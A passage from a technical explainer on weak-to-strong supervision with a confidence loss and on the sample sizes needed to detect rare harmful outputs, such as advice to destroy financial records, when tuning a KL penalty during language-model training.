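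Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, used a similar loss on much smaller models. In their main experiments, a model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. They trained the supervisor to cope with unfamiliar writing styles, then trained the student on its labels. On restyled sentences, the supervisor was 72 per cent accurate and the student was 75 per cent accurate with or without the confidence loss. When they trained both models for fairness or for resistance to adversarial inputs, students did better on those measures with the confidence loss.

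These mixed results are compatible with the large gains reported in 2023. The largest student in the 2025 study had 1 billion parameters, and the earlier work had found no benefit for its smaller students. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a student can become fairer without becoming more accurate. Pawelczyk and colleagues also set the threshold from the proportions of "yes" and "no" in each dataset instead of at half. A developer can't take a value of α for a chat model from either study, because the loss in this form works only for classification. The 2025 study had to leave this loss out of its privacy test, in which the models wrote free text.

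### Rare and unmeasured harms

A flat sweep is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose the tax model's answers include advice to destroy financial records 1 time in 10,000 with the KL penalty and 1 time in 1,000 without it. With three seeds and 500 prompts, the team has 1,500 answers at each setting and should expect 0.15 cases with the penalty and 1.5 without. It will see none at either setting about one time in five. Even two cases at one setting and none at the other would be far from statistically significant.

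Zero cases in n independent answers are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 0.05. For 1,500 answers the limit is 1 in 500, or 2,000 harmful answers in a million. Ignoring variation between training runs, the number of answers needed at each setting for 80 per cent power is roughly

n = 7.84·(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Detecting the tenfold difference takes about 11,000 answers per setting. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000.

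The team can make a rare harm easier to detect by writing prompts that provoke it, but it then has to assume that λ affects provoked and unprovoked answers in the same way. The team can also measure the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, which can rise a long way before the answer appears in a sample.

Adding more prompts won't reveal a harm that no test covers. This matters especially for a KL penalty, which developers use partly to preserve good behaviours of the original model that nobody has listed. If the rate of harmful answers and task accuracy stay flat as λ falls to zero, that is a weaker reason to drop the penalty than to drop a term with one specific, measured aim. One inexpensive check is to show people a random sample of answers from both ends of the sweep, without saying which are which, and ask them to describe any differences.
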